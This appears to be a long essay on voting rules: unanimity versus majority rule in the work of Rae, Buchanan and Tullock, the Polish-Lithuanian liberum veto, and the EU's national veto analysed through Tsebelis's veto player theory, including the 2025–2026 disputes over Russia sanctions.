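Rae's model has its own weakness, because it treats all wishes as equally strong. A farmer who would lose a house to the new bridge counts the same as one who would save a minute on the way to market. Rae set differences in intensity aside because he thought the problem intractable. His voters also make up their minds independently, so each wins some votes and loses others. Under majority rule, a member of a permanent minority could lose every vote even if the average voter does well.

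### Is consent by everyone possible?

Rae went further in his 1975 essay than in his voting model. He thought it logically impossible for everyone to consent, as the railway carriage illustrated. Leaving a road unrepaired is also a policy, and some farmers may not have accepted it.

A group might try to avoid this by requiring everyone's consent to keep a policy as well as to change one. Rae reads the South Carolina politician John C. Calhoun as wanting such a rule. Calhoun wanted his state to escape federal tariffs that were already in force, so a veto over only new laws would not have helped him. But this rule only changes the default from the existing policy to no policy, and the people who wanted the tariff would have to live without it.

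Defenders of unanimity can reply that taxing people for a neighbour's road wrongs them in a way that leaving their own road unrepaired does not. This reply is plausible for the roads, where the objectors only want to keep their money, but weaker when the objector is harming others, such as a factory owner who vetoes a limit on smoke.

Rae's argument is also limited. It shows that unanimity can't guarantee that nobody is overruled, but other rules overrule people too, and Rae acknowledges that they share several of unanimity's faults. The argument most weakens the defence of a high threshold as the next best thing to full consent. If the point of unanimity is that nobody is overruled, requiring all but one to agree already defeats it, because that one person can be overruled.

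### Does unanimity find the improvements?

Buchanan and Tullock could accept that people will sometimes be disappointed and still claim that unanimity is best at picking out changes that harm nobody. Dougherty and Edward (2004) examined this claim mathematically in *The Pareto Efficiency and Expected Costs of k-Majority Rules*. They count a voting rule as successful if it adopts Pareto improvements and otherwise keeps the status quo. Even by this standard, they found conditions in which unanimity succeeds less often than lower thresholds.

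Indifferent voters are enough to cause this. Suppose a repair would help three farmers out of five and make no difference to the other two, who each toss a coin to decide how to vote. Majority rule always adopts the repair, while unanimity adopts it only a quarter of the time. If the other two would instead lose from the repair, majority rule wrongly adopts it and unanimity rightly blocks it. If 80 of every 100 proposals are harmless, majority rule gets 80 right and unanimity gets 40 right. If only 20 are harmless, the figures are 20 and 85. Unanimity therefore makes fewer mistakes than majority rule when most proposals would hurt somebody.

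Dougherty and Edward also proved that the difference between unanimity and other rules can become negligible in large groups. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2015), in *The value of formalism*, found that as the threshold rises, a proposal's chance of passing stays high at first, then drops steeply and stays close to zero. External costs are therefore close to their minimum well before the threshold reaches unanimity, so a group can often require a few votes fewer than unanimity without losing much protection. But a family whose land everyone else wants could then be outvoted.

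A group that votes repeatedly can also reach the Pareto set by steps that hurt some of its members. Dougherty and Edward (2005), in *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto*, modelled votes on random proposals along a single scale, such as the size of a budget. They found that majority rule was almost always better than unanimity at selecting outcomes in the Pareto set.

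For example, five farmers want road budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the present budget is zero. Each prefers budgets closer to their own ideal, so the Pareto set runs from 10 to 50. The farmer who wants 10 would rather have nothing than a budget above 20, so under unanimity the group can move only to budgets below 20. Under majority rule it can move to any budget in the Pareto set. But reaching the Pareto set doesn't mean that the group has chosen well, because the set includes a budget of 50, and four of the five farmers want less than that.

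Experiments with people give mixed results. *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule* (Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues, 2014) found that laboratory groups entered the Pareto set more quickly under majority rule and left it at the same rate under both rules. *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules* (Glassmann and Sauermann, 2012) found that majority rule could produce more total welfare when participants decided on contributions to a shared good.

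*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman 2020) found the opposite in committees that divided a sum of money whose size changed unpredictably. Committees that needed unanimity were at least as efficient as those that used majority rule, and clearly more efficient when waiting for a larger sum was worthwhile. They also seldom delayed without good reason. One likely explanation is that a member who can be left out of a majority has a reason to accept an early deal, while a member with a veto can wait without that risk. Decision costs near unanimity may therefore be lower than Buchanan and Tullock feared, at least in small committees that have only money to divide.

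### How far Buchanan's replies succeed

Buchanan had three main replies to the charge that his theory favours the status quo. One is that people who write a constitution do not know which side of later votes they will be on. This answers critics who think he wanted to give everyone a veto over every law. It does not answer Rae, whose voters are just as uncertain about their future and still do best under majority rule. It also does little for people who inherit a constitution. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan accepts that sons may feel no duty to keep a bargain their fathers made. But if changing the constitution requires unanimity, anyone who benefits from the old bargain can block the change.

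Another reply is that side payments make agreement easier. Suppose that the 55 farmers are about to spend £1,100 of the township's money on their own roads. They would gain £1 each, so the other 45 could offer them £2 each to drop the plan. That would cost the 45 £110 in total and save them £495, so all 100 farmers would be better off. This is a good answer to the complaint that vetoes block worthwhile reforms, provided that nobody holds out for too much and those who want the reform can afford to pay.

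But the 45 farmers would be paying people to stop taking their money. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) observes that a reformer who follows Buchanan must carry compensation to its logical conclusion, and raises the question of what happens when the status quo already favours one group. An essay on Econlib, an economics website, notes that in *The Limits of Liberty* people who are better at predation than production might have to be bought off before they consent to a social contract. Compensation is fair when a reform takes away something people were entitled to, but otherwise it looks more like protection money and may encourage others to make similar threats. A theory that relies only on agreement cannot distinguish the two cases.

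Buchanan's remaining reply is that reform has to start from the existing rules. Vanberg (2004), in *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective*, distinguishes this from the claim that those rules are good, which Buchanan did not make. The reply does not settle who should win when people disagree about changing the rules.

Buchanan answered his critics on that point with a question. If somebody is to change people's rights without their agreement, "who is to do the imposing?" In a 1975 exchange with the economist Warren Samuels, he said that every person's values should count equally and that social scientists had no business imposing their own. This is a fair objection to a planner who acts alone, but it is less convincing against a majority vote, which also counts each person's values equally. Munger and Vanberg suggest a milder reading, in which unanimous agreement is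 sufficient to make a change legitimate but not necessary. That reading is easier to defend, but it no longer rules out reform by majority vote.

Buchanan proposed criticising the status quo by asking whether each person's position under existing rights is close to what they could expect if those rights were renegotiated. If it is not, he thought the people whom the existing rules favour would be wise to give something up. He expected more support for such reforms from people with large holdings of land and other property than from people with valuable skills, because property is easier to take away.

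What people could expect from a new bargain depends on how well they would do in a fight, so a weak person's poor position can pass this test simply because that person is weak. A favoured group can also refuse to give anything up while the state enforces that group's rights, as with A's fifteen units. Buchanan wrote that this situation invites breakdown or revolution.

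## Poland's single-member veto, 1652 to 1791

Wicksell stopped short of requiring full unanimity because a single member could hold out for better terms. The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, one of the largest states in early modern Europe, did require it. From the later seventeenth century, any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could call out "I do not allow it!", ending the session and voiding every law agreed during it. Poles called this right the *liberum veto*, Latin for "free veto".

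The Sejm consisted of the king, a Senate of bishops and high officials, and a Chamber of Deputies. Only nobles, about a tenth of the population, had political rights. They chose the deputies at local assemblies called *sejmiks*, and from 1573 they also elected the king. Since 1505, national laws had needed the approval of all three parts. Many other European kings could issue edicts when their parliaments failed, but the Polish king could not, so a failed session left the country with no new national laws.

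### From consensus to veto

The veto grew out of a looser practice. Czapliński (1970), in *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*, reports that deputies in the sixteenth century increasingly decided by simple majority, and that historians have found no documented case from then of a majority giving way to a minority. Several leading members thought unanimity was the better principle but accepted that applying it strictly would make new laws impossible. From about 1572 the deputies took unanimity more seriously. Even then, a bill could pass despite having opponents, as long as they did not protest in public.

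The Sejm also treated all the laws of one session as a whole, so a firm objection to one could void the rest. Suppose a session agrees on ten laws, and each has an independent 5% chance of provoking an objection. Nine or ten will usually survive if objectors can strike out laws one at a time, but the whole session will fail 40% of the time if one objection voids everything. Before 1652 the deputies did not always apply this principle. In 1611, for example, they dropped some resolutions and passed others.

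In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Lithuania, objected to extending a session of the Sejm, the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, beyond its legal time limit, and the session broke up. Historians often call this the first liberum veto, although Siciński opposed only the extension. It set a precedent because the other deputies accepted that one man's objection was enough. In 1669 Adam Olizar, a deputy from Kyiv, ended a session before its time had run out, and in 1688 a Sejm broke up before it had elected a speaker.

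According to Czapliński, deputies came to see themselves less as representatives of the whole country and more as agents of the sejmiks that had sent them, with instructions to follow. This helps to explain why they stopped giving way to the majority, since a deputy who did so for the country's sake now risked trouble at home.

### What its defenders wanted to protect

Defenders of the veto argued that all nobles were equal and that each deputy spoke for the nobles of his region, so a majority that overruled him treated his region as inferior. The veto was close to Buchanan and Tullock's ideal of unanimity, except that it left out nine-tenths of the population.

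They also feared royal power. In the mid-seventeenth century the king's supporters proposed electing each new king while the old one was still alive, to avoid a dangerous gap between reigns. The magnates (the richest nobles) and their clients saw this as a threat to free elections and insisted that a single deputy had the right to stop it. The quarrel led to civil war. The king abdicated in 1668, and a year later the veto became part of the Cardinal Laws, the basic rules that every king had to accept.

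The nobles feared that a king would take away their parliament's power, as happened in Saxony. In 1697 they elected Saxony's ruler as King Augustus II, and he governed both countries until 1733. Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, describes how Augustus crushed the Saxon parliament's authority, leaving it no real influence over major decisions. He never managed this in Poland, where the nobles could also refuse him laws and taxes, but a Sejm that voted by majority could have refused them too.

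The nobility was religiously divided, and the veto offered each faith some protection from the others. Roháč (2008), in *It Is by Unrule That Poland Stands*, takes a favourable view of the Commonwealth's institutions, which accommodated religious diversity, protected the nobles' freedom and property, and constrained the king. Li, Roland and Xie (2023), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, use a formal model to explain why a veto might keep the peace. If whoever controls the government can persecute everyone else, each group has a reason to fight for control before its rivals get it. In the model, when a society has little cohesion, only an individual veto against persecution removes the risk of such fights.

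Polish history gives this argument limited support. The nobles established religious toleration in 1573, almost eighty years before Siciński's objection. In 1658, six years after it, the Sejm ordered the Polish Brethren, a Protestant group that rejected the Trinity, to convert or leave the country. The liberum veto could also block far more than persecution. A deputy who could block only attacks on his own faith or person would have had the protection that Li and colleagues describe, without the power to stop a tax for the army.

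### How often the Sejm failed

The table shows how many Sejms passed any laws.

| Period | Sejms that passed laws |
|---|---|
| 1572–1652 | 58 of 69 |
| 1674–1696, under John III Sobieski | 6 of 12 |
| 1697–1733, under Augustus II | 8 of 18 |
| 1734–1763, under Augustus III | 1, in 1736 |

The figures for the years before 1652 come from Czapliński, who leaves out the Sejms that met to elect a king. Those for Sobieski's reign come from Kołodziej's *The Legislative Process at the Sejms during the Reign of Jan III*. Vetoes ended 32 of the 53 Sejms that passed nothing between 1573 and 1763.

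Some deputies used the veto for reasons that had little to do with liberty. Perłakowski describes how Kazimierz Pac broke up a Sejm in 1702, during a war with Sweden, after the king passed him over for a court office. Historians say Russia sponsored eleven disruptions between 1697 and 1763, and Prussia and France seven each.

### Taxes, soldiers and the price of rye

A broken Sejm preserved only part of the status quo. The Commonwealth had few permanent taxes, so the Sejm had to keep approving new ones. When a session failed, the king had to ask each sejmik for money separately, and by 1600 there were 74 of them. Noble privileges, however, stayed in force until the Sejm changed them. A single veto could therefore preserve a landowner's privileges while cutting off money for the country's defence.

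Poland's central revenue fell after the sixteenth century, while other European states were collecting more. Its army also remained small. *The Government Act* (Górny, Jankowski and colleagues, 2021) puts it at 18,500 soldiers in 1788, when Poland bordered Russia, Prussia and Austria.

Merchants also depended on the Sejm. It set common tax rates, punished landlords who collected illegal tolls, regulated the coinage, and told the regions to use the same measures for grain. Its courts and commissioners enforced these rules only while it was in session. When sessions failed, local lords could more easily charge private tolls, and taxes could differ between regions.

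Rye prices give a rough measure of the damage. If rye costs more in Warsaw than in Lublin, merchants carry it there until the price difference just covers transport, tolls and other expenses. A wide price gap between two cities therefore suggests that trade between them is expensive. Between 1505 and 1772, a typical successful Sejm, which lasted about fifty days, reduced the next year's price gaps between Polish cities by an estimated third. Cities in the neighbouring Holy Roman Empire, which had similar weather but lay outside the Sejm's authority, showed no such effect.

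Trouble in the grain market does not seem to have caused the vetoes. They came at every level of rye prices, and more often towards the end of a king's reign, when the dispute over the succession revived. The pattern also holds in peacetime, which matters because war could have disrupted both parliament and trade. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate rests on only a few pairs of cities.

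Magnates gained most from the Sejm's weakness. They dominated the sejmiks, which took over much of the government, and with less control from above they could raise rents and tighten serfdom. This harmed the peasants, who had no veto to stop it, like Clara when she has no vote on the harbour.

### A legal way round the veto

The nobles could decide by majority if they formed a *confederation*, a league whose members swore to pursue a common cause. Polish custom treated confederations as a lawful form of resistance. If the Sejm turned itself into one, a lone deputy could not stop it. In 1696, for example, Łukasz Horodyński broke up the Sejm that had met to arrange a royal election, but Perłakowski recounts that a confederation revived it almost at once.

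Confederations made the veto less absolute in practice than in law. In an emergency, deputies could bypass an objector by forming a confederation, if enough of them were willing to join. But they had to form a new one each time, and the veto returned when it ended. The veto was also an unreliable protection for dissenters, since a well-organised group could suspend it just when dissenters most needed it.

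Reformers made a more lasting change between 1764 and 1766, when the Sejm accepted majority voting on most tax and economic questions. This might have let the state pay its soldiers while keeping the veto for matters such as religion. But conservatives, with foreign support, defended the veto, and new Cardinal Laws confirmed it in 1768. Russia guaranteed the constitution, so its army now backed a rule that many nobles regarded as the basis of their freedom. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took large parts of the Commonwealth in the first of three partitions.

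### Abolition by majority vote

The Sejm that abolished the veto opened in October 1788, while Russia was at war with Turkey. Its members formed a confederation on the second day. Grześkowiak-Krwawicz (2018), in *Constitution of 3 May 1791*, calls it the first Sejm since 1776 with a chance to attempt major reform. Within two weeks it voted for an army of 100,000, though the soldiers existed only on paper. In 1789 it taxed the income of landowners and the Church. It passed about 500 laws in under four years.

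The king and a few allies drafted the new constitution in secret and brought it before the Sejm on 3 May 1791. They ignored the rule that deputies should receive printed bills in advance, and some opponents had not yet returned from the Easter break. Górny and colleagues report that 110 of the 182 members present supported it and 72 opposed it. Under the old rule, any one of those 72 deputies could have ended the session. The supporters were only about a fifth of the roughly 530 people who sat in the Sejm during those years, so this was a weak form of majority consent.

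The Sejm Library's *Article VI* let a majority decide "every thing, and every where", and abolished the liberum veto and confederations as "ruinous to society". The drafters still wanted to prevent frequent changes to the constitution, so they provided for a special Sejm to revise it every twenty-five years. This gave the existing rules some protection but also guaranteed opponents a regular chance to try to change them.

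The constitution lasted little more than a year. Russia invaded in May 1792, with help from Polish magnates who had formed their own confederation against the reforms, and Prussia abandoned its alliance with the Commonwealth. In 1793 another confederated Sejm, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, approved a second partition. The three neighbours divided the rest in 1795.

### Was the veto to blame?

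Many historians treat the veto as a major cause of the Commonwealth's fall, but other causes would have done great damage without it. In the mid-seventeenth century, before vetoes became routine, the country faced a Cossack uprising, wars with Russia and Sweden, and Turkish incursions. Its economy shrank in the seventeenth century and stagnated in the eighteenth, when a larger share of Sejms failed. If the veto had been the main cause of the economic decline, the economy should have done worse in the eighteenth century.

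The magnates' power may explain some of what people blame on the veto. Deputies already professed unanimity between 1572 and 1652, yet five Sejms in six passed laws. The later failures therefore depended on who used the rule and whether they wanted the Sejm to work. Majority rule would have taken away the magnates' easiest way to block the Sejm, but they would still have had their estates, private followers and local assemblies.

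The neighbours' armies are the best explanation for the partitions themselves. Russia invaded after the Sejm had abolished the veto, and a Sejm that decided by majority approved the partition of 1793. Majority voting could not save Poland, because its neighbours were determined to divide it and it had too few soldiers to stop them.

But the veto partly caused the shortage of soldiers. For most of the century before 1788, the Sejm could not reliably raise taxes or enlarge the army, and the reforms that followed came too late to prepare the country for war. The veto probably did more to prevent recovery than to start the decline. It is also hard to defend as a way to protect the nobles' laws, which was its purpose. Each veto kept those laws in place, but the default still got worse as Poland's neighbours grew stronger. In 1795 those neighbours abolished the state, and with it the only government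 that could uphold the laws.

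## The European Union's national veto and the theory of veto players

The European Union gives each of its 27 national governments a veto over foreign policy, tax and several other matters, but passes most of its laws by a large majority. Its governments negotiate and vote under both rules in the same institution, the Council of the EU, where one minister represents each country. This makes it easier to see what a veto changes.

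### Which decisions need every government

The table follows the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?*

| Rule | What it takes | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No government votes against | Foreign and security policy, admitting new members, harmonising indirect taxes such as VAT, the long-term budget |
| Qualified majority | 15 of 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population | About 80% of legislation |
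| Simple majority | 14 of 27 governments | Procedure, requests for studies |

RANE's *The EU and the Unanimity Trap* (2018) also lists approval of the EU's treaties among the matters that need unanimity. A government that wants to abolish the veto therefore needs the consent of those that want to keep it.

An abstention does not block a decision that requires unanimity, but it counts as a vote against under a qualified majority. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* explains that at least four governments must oppose a law to block it, so the three largest countries cannot do so by themselves. It adds that the number of governments needed to pass a proposal rises from 15 to 20 when the proposal comes from neither the European Commission, which drafts most EU laws, nor the EU's foreign policy chief.

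The political scientist George Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, measured how demanding these rules are by counting the coalitions that could pass a law. When the EU had 25 members, they could divide into supporters and opponents of a proposal in about 33.6 million ways. Of these, 10% would pass a law under the 55% and 65% thresholds, compared with 3.6% under the rules then in force and only a single combination under unanimity. Tsebelis counts every combination as equally likely, and warns that governments with similar wishes may form winning coalitions far more often than the count suggests.

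### What veto players can agree on

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) had already proposed a more general way to compare political systems. It defined a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The US president is one, and so is each party that a coalition government needs for its majority. When the EU decides by unanimity, each of its 27 member states is a veto player. Tsebelis expanded the theory into a book in 2002.

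The theory places policies on a map. Suppose three governments, Red, Green and Blue, must agree on how much aid to give a neighbouring country and how high a tariff to charge its attacker. Aid increases from west to east and the tariff from south to north. Each government has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it, with €1 billion of aid counting the same as one percentage point of tariff. The current policy is €5 billion of aid and a 3% tariff.

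| Government | Favourite aid | Favourite tariff | Distance from a 3% tariff | Distance from a 5% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | €2 billion | 5% | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Green | €8 billion | 5% | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Blue | €5 billion | 11% | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Raising the tariff to 5% while leaving aid alone brings policy closer to all three governments' favourite points, so they can agree on it. We can draw a circle around each government's favourite point that passes through the status quo. Each government prefers any policy inside its own circle to the status quo. The *winset* is the area where all the circles overlap, and it contains every policy that could replace the status quo. Here it is a narrow lens that stretches from a 3% tariff to just under 7%, and at its widest covers aid between €4.4 billion and €5.6 billion.

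The outcome within the lens depends on who makes the proposal. If Blue can make a single final offer, it will propose a tariff of almost 7%, which Red and Green will barely prefer to the present one. In the same position, Red would propose a 5% tariff and a cut in aid to just over €4.4 billion.

If the tariff already stands at 7%, the present policy lies inside the triangle formed by the three favourite points. Every move takes the policy further from at least one of those points, so the winset is empty. Tsebelis's followers call the set of policies that no unanimous vote can change the *unanimity core*. On this map, the core is the triangle, including its edges, which is also the Pareto set.

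Tsebelis names three things that make policy stable:

- **The number of veto players.** As in Gaus's example of the four laws, adding one can shrink the winset but never enlarge it. But a newcomer whose favourite point lies inside the triangle makes no difference, because it likes every change that the other three like. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed".
- **The distance between them.** If Red wanted €4 billion of aid and Green €6 billion, the lens would be about twice as wide.
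- **How united each of them is.** Suppose Red is a cabinet that decides by majority. If its ministers all want the same thing, they behave like one person. If they disagree, several different majorities are possible, and some of them will accept changes that a united cabinet would refuse.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, shows that unity has the opposite effect in a body that needs a qualified majority, because a united body reaches the threshold more easily than a divided one. Therefore, the more alike the EU's governments are, the more laws they can change by qualified majority.

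Tsebelis's European example is the Single European Act of 1987. Until then, the Council normally required unanimity by informal agreement, even where the treaties allowed a majority vote. The Act brought majority voting into use, and within five years the governments had passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market. The speed of the change suggests that the voting rule mattered. But all the governments had to consent to the Act. They probably did so because they already wanted a single market, and that shared goal would also have made the laws easier to pass.

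The theory does not cover whether stability is good. Tsebelis writes that people who like the status quo will like whatever makes it hard to change, and he is surprised by how often others forget this.

### Does distance really prevent reform?

A player with a veto can by definition block a change, so the claim worth testing is that governments change policy less when the parties in them are further apart.

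Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) tested veto player theory in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, using about 5,600 reforms of welfare, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries. They collected the reforms from more than 1,000 country reports written for businesses and governments over some twenty years, and checked them against surveys by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. For each country and year, they compared the number of reforms with how far apart the two most distant governing parties were in their views, as estimated from election manifestos. They also accounted for recessions, high unemployment and how far each government's views differed from those of its predecessors.

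Across all types of government taken together, they found no support for the theory. But distance reduced the number of reforms in *minimal winning* coalitions, where the government would lose its majority if any party left. In a larger coalition, the other parties can sometimes outvote one that objects, and a minority government has to win over parties outside the cabinet. So distance seems to matter when every party's agreement is necessary, as every government's is under EU unanimity. However, the evidence comes from national cabinets, and it counts reforms without measuring their size.

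An earlier test had looked more favourable to the theory. Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, found that governments with a wider range of views passed fewer important labour laws in 15 countries between 1981 and 1991. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that the most diverse governments passed only about one law fewer than single-party governments. Without four unusual governments, three of which had been in office for a very long time, the result would not be statistically significant.

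Ganghof's main criticism is that researchers can rarely measure what veto players want. The theory concerns preferences about particular laws, but the available data usually place parties on a general left-right scale. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand also cut taxes on companies and high earners. They were still on the left, but Ganghof thinks they had come to believe that high rates no longer served their aims. If all the parties in a country change their minds in this way, it may not matter how many of them have a veto.

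This also makes the theory hard to refute, since a researcher whose test fails can blame the scale. Manifestos improve on fixed scores because parties rewrite them for each election, but they still show a party's general outlook better than its view of a particular tax. Ganghof concludes that the theory works better as a framework for thinking than as a set of predictions. He adds that a party may reject a deal it prefers to the status quo if helping the government would lose it votes. A national leader who faces an election may have a similar reason to use the EU veto.

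### The chance of pleasing all 27

If nobody can measure what governments want, one can still ask how often they could agree if their wishes were random. Each government's wish can be represented as an arrow pointing from the status quo towards its favourite policy. A government likes any small step that points less than 90 degrees away from its arrow. Each government therefore likes half of all possible steps and dislikes the other half.

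Suppose three governments are deciding on two issues, which can be drawn as a map. For each government, a line through the status quo separates the changes it supports from those it opposes. The three lines cut the map into six slices, each with a different set of supporters. There are eight possible sets, from all three governments to none, so only six of the eight occur. If the directions in which the governments want to move policy are random, the chance that one of the slices has unanimous support is 6/8, or 75%. With 27 governments, there are 54 slices and about 134 million possible sets, so the chance falls to about four in ten million.

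The mathematician James Wendel published the general formula in 1962. For *n* players and *d* issues, the chance that some step pleases everyone is

[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] / 2^(n−1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. For three players and two issues this gives (1 + 2)/4, which is again 75%.

| Issues | 3 players | 10 players | 27 players |
|---|---|---|---|
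| 1 | 25% | 0.2% | 1 in 67 million |
| 2 | 75% | 2% | 4 in 10 million |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 27 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement becomes less likely with more players but more likely with more issues. With 27 governments, going from two issues to ten raises the chance of agreement from almost nothing to about one in twelve. This is why diplomats negotiate *package deals*. Suppose Red wants a pipeline, Green a farm fund and Blue a naval base, and each project is worth 3 to the government that wants it but leaves each of the others worse off by 1. Under unanimity each project would fail by itself, but the three together leave every government better off by 1. The farmers who traded votes under majority rule could make the other farmers pay for wasteful repairs, whereas under unanimity any government can veto a package that would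 leave it worse off. Such a package can still harm people who have no vote.

The formula assumes that a government is as likely to want any change as its exact opposite, and that one government's wishes are unrelated to another's. European governments share allies, markets and enemies, so they often want the same thing and agree far more often than the table suggests. The formula also assumes that governments vote honestly, make no side payments and consider only small steps, since a large one could overshoot what some of them want. It further assumes that they can adjust each issue separately and are willing to trade one for another. The formula shows only that a suitable package exists. Finding one among ten issues takes a lot of bargaining, which Buchanan and Tullock would count as a decision cost.

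Past agreements can also lower the true chance. Once governments have reached the Pareto set, the chance is zero until circumstances or somebody's wishes change.

### Sanctions that expire

Both the map and the formula assume that the present policy continues when a vote fails. Some policies expire instead, as the no-smoking rule did at the border.

The EU's sanctions against Russia work in the same way. Any government can block new sanctions, which preserves the status quo, or end existing ones by blocking their renewal, which changes it. In both cases the veto protects what happens by default.

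An expiry date makes sanctions easier to adopt, because a doubtful government knows it can end them later. It also gives every government a regular chance to demand something in return for its vote. If each renewal had an independent 5% chance of failing, sanctions renewed every six months would have a 60% chance of lasting five years. With yearly renewals, the chance would be 77%.

In June 2026 the EU's leaders agreed to extend sanctions against Russia by twelve months instead of the usual six, a change that required unanimity. According to ta3's *Lídri EÚ predĺžili sankcie proti Rusku o ďalších dvanásť mesiacov* (2026), the longer period leaves fewer opportunities to veto the sanctions. Teraz.sk's *Lídri EÚ sa dohodli na predĺžení sankcií voči Rusku o 12 mesiacov* (2026) reports that all the members also endorsed a joint statement on Ukraine for the first time since March 2025, when the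 Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán refused to sign one. Orbán had lost an election in April 2026.

A separate set of sanctions, on individual Russians, was due to expire on 15 September. Slovakia rejected a proposal to extend these by twelve months as well, Machová reports in *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko* (2026). Kenyon writes in *Slovakia Blocks EU Russia Sanctions Rollover* (2026) that Slovakia wanted the EU to take two businessmen, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, off the list. Euronews' *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026) reports that France sided with Slovakia, but Kenyon says that France supported renewal and had offered to drop Usmanov as a compromise. With one day left, the governments extended the sanctions by seven days to continue negotiating, according to HNonline's *EÚ predĺžila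 sankcie proti ruským občanom o sedem dní* (2026).

Slovakia's threat worked because the other governments feared losing the whole list more than they minded removing two names, whether or not Slovakia wanted all the sanctions to end. If the sanctions had been permanent, any other government could have refused Slovakia's request to remove the two names without risking the rest of the list.

### How the EU froze Russia's assets without unanimity

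The EU had frozen the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, also by a decision that all the governments had to renew every six months. One refusal could have let Russia take back about €210 billion. On 12 December 2025 the Council replaced this arrangement with a ban on transferring the assets, which needed only a qualified majority. *Article 122 TFEU*, an analysis by the Swedish research institute SIEPS, calls this a "bold legal workaround".

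Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council take "measures appropriate to the economic situation" in a crisis. In *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), the Council argues that Russia would spend the money on its war and on sabotage in Europe, and that both would damage the EU's economy. The ban is to end when Russia has stopped the war, paid Ukraine enough for its reconstruction, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Commission must review the ban every year, starting by the end of 2026. To wind it down, the Council needs a proposal from the Commission and another qualified majority.

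The new rule reversed the default, as the table shows.

| Decision | Result without agreement | Who can cause this result |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting new sanctions | No new sanctions | Any one government |
| Renewing existing sanctions | The sanctions end | Any one government |
| Releasing the central bank's assets | The assets stay frozen | 13 governments, or at least four with more than 35% of the population |

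Orbán, who was still in office, called the step unlawful. Belgium, which holds most of the assets, agreed to the ban. But according to SIEPS, Belgium also joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in stating that the decision should not set a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. In Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), legal scholars argue that the ban is mainly foreign policy and that the EU exceeded its powers.

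The Council's economic argument is plausible, since the war has already cost its members a great deal. But almost every important foreign policy decision affects the economy, so the same argument could remove the veto from many of them. The European Parliament also has no vote on measures under Article 122, so the governments bypassed both the national veto and Parliament by using it.

Like the Polish nobles who formed confederations, the EU's governments found an at least arguably lawful way round a veto they could not abolish. This method covered only the central bank's money. The sanctions on individuals still needed unanimous renewal, so Slovakia could threaten to block it nine months later. SIEPS had warned that a government outvoted under Article 122 might respond by vetoing other decisions.

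### The letter of eleven governments

In September 2026, eleven governments asked the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, to look for ways to limit the veto. The signatories were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* quotes their warning that a culture of consensus must help the EU act, "otherwise we will have legitimacy but no strength".

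One of their proposals was to make more use of *constructive abstention*. Under Article 31 of the European Union's main treaty, a government can abstain from a foreign policy decision and declare that it will not apply the decision. It must still accept that the decision commits the EU, and must not obstruct it. These abstentions block the decision only if they come from at least a third of the member states, representing at least a third of the EU's population. This resembles standing aside in bodies that decide by consensus.

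Constructive abstention suits a government that doesn't want to take part but doesn't mind if the others go ahead. It works well for projects the others can carry out alone, such as training a neighbour's soldiers. It works less well for a travel ban, because people can move freely between most EU countries and the ban's targets may enter through one that doesn't apply it. Abstention also doesn't help when a government wants to stop the others or wants something in return for its vote.

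The eleven also asked governments not to link foreign policy decisions to unrelated disputes. This would make it harder for a government to block sanctions just to get, say, a larger share of the budget. But package deals also depend on linking issues, and the Wendel calculation suggests that 27 governments will seldom agree without them. Money from the budget compensates a government that objects to sanctions because they would hurt its economy, but rewards one that is only pretending to object. As in Wicksell's parliament, the others often cannot tell the two apart.

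Their remaining proposal was to examine where the treaty already allows a move to qualified majority voting. Article 31 permits it for some decisions, such as those carrying out a strategy the leaders have agreed unanimously. Even then, a government can stop the vote by citing vital reasons of national policy, and the matter may go back to the leaders, who must decide unanimously. The leaders can extend majority voting to more areas, but only by unanimous agreement and never to decisions with military implications. The eleven would need four more governments to reach even a qualified majority.

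In EUalive's *CFSP*, the analyst Jan Muś explains why smaller states might want to keep the veto. Sanctions cost some countries more than others, because some depend heavily on one energy supplier or export market while others can absorb the loss. A veto gives a small country formal protection that does not depend on its wealth or contacts. Without it, the country would have to build a coalition, which takes diplomats, allies and something to offer in return. Muś accepts that the EU needs more flexible rules, but warns that they would give more influence to countries that already have it.

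Under unanimity, every government's vote was equally necessary. Tsebelis's figures for the 25-member EU give a rough idea of how much influence small countries would lose without it. The figures imply that under the 55% and 65% thresholds, Germany's vote decided the outcome in about four times as many coalitions as Luxembourg's. But Germany had well over a hundred times as many people, so Luxembourg would still have had far more influence than its population alone would give it. That may be one reason Luxembourg, Denmark and Finland were willing to sign the letter.

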